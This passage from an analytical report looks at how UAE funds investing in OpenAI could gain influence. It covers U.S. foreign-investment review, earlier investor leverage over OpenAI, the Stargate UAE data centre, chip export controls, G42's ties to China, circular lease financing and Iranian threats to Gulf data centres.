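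Congress extended the committee's reach in 2018 to some investments that fall far short of control. The extension covers businesses that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. OpenAI very probably qualifies, if only because of the personal information that more than a billion users give it. The committee can review even a tiny foreign stake in such a business if the investor also gets any of the following:

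- access to technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer, or the right to nominate either
- a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

MGX therefore faces a trade-off between gaining rights and avoiding review. The committee probably has no authority over the purchase if MGX buys ordinary shares and receives only financial reports, but it can review the deal if MGX asks for an observer or access to unreleased models. The rights that would worry critics most are largely the ones that allow a review. The rules do not cover softer influence, such as an investor's ability to withhold money from the next round.

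State ownership matters less for a stake this small. Most filings are voluntary. A filing becomes compulsory when an investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government holds at least 49% of that investor. At OpenAI's autumn price, a 25% stake would cost more than $400 billion. A separate rule requires filings for some businesses with export-controlled technology, but only if the investor gains control or one of the rights listed above.

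Investors from a few close allies, including Britain, Canada and Australia, can qualify for exemptions from parts of these rules. The UAE was not on that list when the Trump administration began work on a separate fast track for allied investors in 2025. Under that plan, the Treasury would collect information about regular investors in advance to speed up reviews of their deals. The policy makes faster treatment depend on how limited an investor's ties to China are. The fast track would shorten a review of MGX, but the committee could still conduct one.

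The committee has acted against Gulf investment in AI before. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had forced a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco to sell its stake in Rain, an AI chip startup that Altman had also backed. The case shows that the committee can undo a Gulf investment after it closes. But it is a poor guide to how officials would treat a small stake in OpenAI, because Rain was far smaller and designed hardware, and the fund had led one of its investment rounds.

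Accounts of the autumn round do not mention any review of MGX's stakes in OpenAI or its rivals. The committee must by law keep its cases confidential, so a review could have taken place without becoming public. MGX may also have had no need to file, because its purchases were small and passive.

### Investors who have swayed OpenAI

Microsoft's early partnership with OpenAI is the clearest case of an investor limiting the company. In 2019 OpenAI gave Microsoft extensive rights over its work in exchange for the expensive cloud computing it needed. The deal also restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI removed that restriction only in the October 2025 restructuring, after nearly a year of reportedly tense negotiations.

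Microsoft's power came from a contract and from supplying something OpenAI could not easily get elsewhere. MGX has no reported contract of that kind. But OpenAI accepted Microsoft's terms when it was short of resources and remained under them for six years. That is a reason to read the conditions attached to any rescue money closely, however small the stake.

SoftBank used its 2025 investment to influence how OpenAI organised itself, making $22.5 billion of it conditional on OpenAI completing its restructuring (SiliconANGLE, *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake*, 2025). That payment was larger than the target for the whole autumn round, so OpenAI had a strong reason to finish the restructuring.

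The investor's money also had limited influence in this case. OpenAI had proposed a restructuring in December 2024, months before SoftBank's commitment, so SoftBank was pushing it to do something it already wanted. The attorneys general still obtained 20 concessions, including that the Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors, which the original plan would have ended. The UAE funds were discussing less than half as much money, and nobody has reported that they attached a condition to it.

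The events of November 2023 are a better test of influence without formal rights. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by Fan and Nguyen, recounts that OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November and that he soon returned to power. Microsoft had no seat on that board, so it could not vote to reinstate him. It offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The board gave way within five days, and most of the directors who had fired Altman left.

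Microsoft's offer worked because the employees were willing to accept it. They also had money at stake, since the investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares and the firing put that sale in doubt. MGX has also bought shares from OpenAI employees, and it could disappoint them by declining to buy more. But it is one of many possible buyers, and it does not run a technology company that could hire OpenAI's researchers and give them the computers to continue their work.

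OpenAI has also made it harder to remove Altman again. Removal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was once enough, according to Shopifreaks' summary of testimony by the Columbia law professor David Schizer. The change protects Altman from investors who want to replace him, but it also makes it harder for the board to remove him for being too accommodating to investors.

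## Whether computing agreements tie OpenAI to the UAE

A shareholder with 1% of OpenAI has very little formal power over it, though a company that houses its computers, or the government of the country they are in, could have much more. Since 2025, OpenAI has planned to use a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and it was discussing more capacity in the UAE while seeking investment from the country's funds. But as of mid-September 2026 it had reportedly not signed a lease for the site, and no signing has become public since.

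### Compute talks alongside the investment

CNBC reported on 22 October, citing one person, that OpenAI was negotiating for more compute from the UAE. 凤凰网's summary describes a commercial agreement separate from the new investment. On 30 October the Financial Times reported that the UAE's investment was part of a deal that would also give OpenAI an option to lease new capacity in the region. Neither CNBC nor the Financial Times is known to have reported that one was a condition of the other.

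CNBC's description could fit either an option to rent the capacity or a promise to rent a minimum amount. With an option, OpenAI could take the investors' money and owe no rent if it never used the capacity. The promise would tie it to the UAE much more firmly.

The talks are surprising because OpenAI seemed to be backing away from the UAE a month earlier. On 16 September, the Russian business news agency Prime cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI appeared to have paused its plan to lease the Abu Dhabi data centre after the war damaged similar sites. OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper. A few days earlier, it had told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure with the UAE. That could be true of the construction even if OpenAI had paused its plan to lease the data centre.

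OpenAI may have returned to the subject because it wanted Emirati money, as critics of Gulf investment would expect. It may also have been discussing safer sites, or have thought an option would let it keep its place without taking on the risk. The timing fits all three explanations.

### What Altman signed in Abu Dhabi

Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, while Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed looked on. Stanciuc reports that under one of them, OpenAI's models help officials check permit and certificate applications against government rules. A pilot is already running on food imports, and officials still make the final decisions.

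In another agreement, Mubadala will work with OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, to use AI to find investments and assess their risks. Inception42 also signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE, and the two will develop products for large organisations there.

OpenAI also has partners in energy, the state oil company ADNOC and G42. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Altman appeared with senior officials at the opening of an energy conference in Abu Dhabi to announce an ambitious plan for the industry. The article gives no contract value or computing capacity for the plan. It also covers the UAE group's investment, but doesn't report that either depends on the other.

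These agreements mostly make OpenAI a supplier to the UAE, whereas a lease would make it a customer. OpenAI still depends on the UAE to some extent, because it would lose income if the Emirati side ended the agreements. But a government that builds its permit checks around OpenAI's models would also find a dispute with the company awkward.

The permit pilot runs on chips in UAE data centres, through what OpenAI calls its local inference service (inference means running a trained model). OpenAI therefore already relies on some Emirati computing capacity, though a food-import pilot needs very little.

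### Stargate UAE

The data centre that OpenAI planned to lease, Stargate UAE, is the first part of the UAE–US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. Stargate UAE would be able to draw one gigawatt of electrical power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the whole campus would be able to draw five.

G42 leads the project, and its data centre company, Khazna, is building it. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), describes G42 as controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, who also chairs MGX. According to Converge Digest, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster together, Nvidia will supply the chips and Cisco the networking equipment. These accounts describe OpenAI as an operator and do not mention it owning a share of the buildings.

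| Part of the project | Planned capacity | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | Two buildings complete, working capacity not public |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 megawatts | In October 2025 G42 expected the full gigawatt within three years |
| Rest of the campus | 4 gigawatts | Likely to move to several sites around the UAE |

The first phase is running somewhat late. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, told a conference in December 2025 that it would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). By June the aim was to have it operating before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on 8 December that two buildings for the 200 megawatts were complete, but Khazna itself announced that construction stages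 were finished, according to الاتحاد's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026). The operators must still install and test chips before a finished building can do any computing, so the working capacity could be anything from zero to 200 megawatts.

Accounts of who will use the cluster also differ. UAE Preferred describes it as dedicated to American companies, while Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, talked about connecting every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced models. Both could be right if American companies run the computers and sell the results locally. OpenAI wrote that the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, which suggests running models for nearby customers. If that were OpenAI's main use of the site, losing it would disrupt service in the region but would not stop the company from training its next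 model elsewhere.

### How American chips get to Abu Dhabi

The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to the UAE since October 2023. The ordinary process has four steps:

1. The exporter, such as Nvidia or a server maker, applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It names the chips, the buyer and the intended use.
2. The bureau consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can object or ask for conditions.
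3. The bureau refuses the licence or grants it, often with limits on who may use the chips and a duty to report on them.
4. The exporter ships the chips. American rules still apply after delivery, so the buyer may need permission to send them to another country.

The preliminary agreement of May 2025 did not replace these steps. That November, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42 on the condition that G42 meet security and reporting requirements.

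The 35,000 chips were not enough to fill the first phase. If each chip needs two to three kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, they would draw 70 to 105 megawatts. At the same rate, the full gigawatt would need more than 300,000 chips, which is more than G42 would receive in three years under the preliminary agreement. Most of the other imports were to go to American companies operating in the UAE.

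If Warren was right that the July 2026 changes let G42 get chips without a licence, officials no longer examine each order before it ships and have to rely on conditions set in advance and inspections afterwards.

All this is mainly meant to prevent diversion, which is the use of American chips by anyone Washington wants to keep them from, above all in China. The obvious form is smuggling, which inspectors can look for by counting the hardware. But a Chinese company could also rent the chips over the internet under another name. Because the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi, only checks on customers and how they use the chips would reveal this. It would be harder to do at Stargate UAE, where two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would control access to the machines. Their involvement offers less protection for any chips that G42 runs itself.

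### G42's links with China

American officials had particular reasons to worry about G42, which used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology group, and had invested in Chinese companies, including TikTok's parent, ByteDance. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on fears in Washington that G42 could pass American technology to China. In January 2024 the chairman of a House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42.

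G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, and G42 later announced that it had sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments.

Inspectors can check whether G42 has removed Huawei equipment. G42's sale of its Chinese investments is less convincing evidence of a break with China, because press reports said that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the fund that held them. Abu Dhabi may have kept an interest in the investments even though G42 no longer held them.

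In 2025 the UAE made a broader promise to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times. It did not give up trade with China, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* calls the UAE's largest trading partner.

The history matters to OpenAI because Washington could tighten the rules again if it stopped trusting G42. OpenAI might then be paying for a data centre that could not get newer chips, even if its own relations with Abu Dhabi were good.

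### How investment could return as rent

Suppose the UAE group buys $5 billion of new OpenAI shares, and OpenAI then leases a data centre from G42 and pays $5 billion in rent over several years. Companies under Sheikh Tahnoon's direction would have received as much cash as they paid out, and the UAE group would still own the shares. This is circular financing, in which an investor's money comes back as payment to a supplier linked to the investor.

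The arrangement may be genuine, since OpenAI gets the use of real computers that G42 has to build, power and maintain. In effect, the UAE has exchanged computing capacity for part of its stake in OpenAI. OpenAI may be content with that because it would have spent much of the money on compute anyway.

But the price of the shares becomes harder to interpret. If G42 makes a 20% profit on the rent, it earns $1 billion. If it would not have won the lease without the investment, that profit reduces Abu Dhabi's net cost for the shares from $5 billion to $4 billion. This is a 20% discount, equivalent to valuing OpenAI at $1 trillion instead of $1.25 trillion. Another investor who took the UAE's purchase as evidence that $1.25 trillion was a fair price would be misled. If OpenAI would have rented from G42 anyway, there is no discount.

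The lease would also give G42 a reason to build more capacity, which could help OpenAI earn more revenue and justify a higher valuation. MGX could then report a gain on its existing shares and find it easier to invest again. This cycle depends on customers eventually paying for the computing. If they don't, Abu Dhabi could lose money on its shares and lose its tenant at the same time.

The rent could be large relative to the investment. Stargate UAE is a $30 billion project, so recovering its cost over five years would take $6 billion a year, before electricity, borrowing costs and profit. The first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the cluster, would account for $1.2 billion of that. At those rates, a $5 billion investment would cover about four years' rent on the first phase, or ten months' rent on the whole cluster.

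OpenAI has a better documented arrangement of this kind with SoftBank. *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* (Kanchwala) describes a lease from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, on a site ten times the planned size of Stargate UAE. SoftBank is a large OpenAI shareholder and would collect part of the rent. Nvidia, which also promised to invest in OpenAI, is backing the financing for the first half of the site, acting as the exclusive chip supplier, and investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

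OpenAI's spending in the United States could also return money to the UAE. MGX, an investor in OpenAI, owns Aligned Data Centers with its partners, so if OpenAI rented space from Aligned, some of the rent would go to MGX. Nobody has reported such a lease.

In the UAE, the investment is well under way, but a return payment has not been established. A signed lease would be the first evidence of one. Stronger evidence would be a clause making the investment depend on the lease, a minimum amount OpenAI had to rent, or a rent well above what other suppliers charge. It would also help to know whether the UAE group paid for its shares entirely in cash.

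OpenAI's IPO prospectus may fill some of these gaps. American companies must disclose contracts that are material to their business, which could include a large lease. They must also disclose dealings with shareholders who own more than 5%, but MGX probably owns too little for that rule to apply. OpenAI might therefore never disclose a small lease from G42.

### What the war has done to Gulf data centres

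Data centres in the Gulf are within range of Iranian missiles and drones, a physical risk that owning OpenAI shares does not create. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026. Six months later, Prime relayed a report that the sites were still barely functioning. Amazon had advised customers to move their data to other regions and had given no date for completing repairs.

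Iran has specifically threatened OpenAI's site. In March its Revolutionary Guards said that facilities in the region linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets, according to Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news service. In April Iran's armed forces issued a video that warned Stargate UAE could be next and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been attacked.

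The UAE is changing its plans in response. Reuters' sources expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Some would be underground, and the most sensitive military systems would be inside mountains. The new design includes interceptors and electronic jamming, and might add blast-resistant concrete and backup power. G42 said work was going as planned. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

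Dispersing the data centres will help least with the first phase, which OpenAI needs soonest. The sources expected that phase to go ahead at the original site with extra protection, while the later phases moved elsewhere. Dispersal also works better for answering customers' questions, which each site can do on its own, than for training a large model, which is easier when all the chips are close together.

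Supporters of the project think companies will accept the danger. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reported that speakers at a June forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from Gulf investment. Continued construction supports this view. According to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, state-backed companies kept building after taking steps to protect workers. But the builders are mostly spending Emirati money, so OpenAI's reported pause is better evidence of how a tenant views the danger.

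### Legal control and the cost of leaving

American law governs the UAE's shares in OpenAI. Abu Dhabi can sell its shares or decline to buy more, but it cannot use them to shut down a computer. The Emirati state has more control over a data centre on its territory, where it controls the land, the power supply and the police. It could order an inspection or demand data even if the lease ruled this out, and OpenAI would have to contest this from abroad.

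Using that power would seriously harm the UAE's own interests. G42 wants other American customers, and Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with companies including Google and Microsoft. Seizing equipment or cutting off a tenant would frighten them away and give Washington a reason to stop chip exports to the UAE. The American government therefore also has leverage over the site, and OpenAI would need the two governments to stay on good terms with each other.

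A computing lease can also be harder to leave than an investment. OpenAI doesn't have to repay its shareholders if relations sour, and an investor who wants to leave can usually sell its shares. But a tenant may owe rent for years on computers it no longer uses. OpenAI's Ohio lease runs for 20 years. A similar lease in Abu Dhabi would span several American presidencies, and the reasons for signing it might no longer apply by the time it ended.

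OpenAI could also lose some customers if it left the UAE. If Emirati agencies required their data to stay in the country, OpenAI would have to keep running computers there or give up their business. The five-year agreement with Inception42 could make that choice harder each year, as more schools, companies and government departments used the models.

For now OpenAI could leave with little loss, because it has other places to put its chips. Emirates 24|7's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI was in talks for about 300 megawatts at an SB Energy site for its own chips, which is 50% more than the entire first phase in Abu Dhabi. An unused option would not change this much, but a long lease on the full gigawatt would, especially if OpenAI signed it when it was short of both money and computing power.
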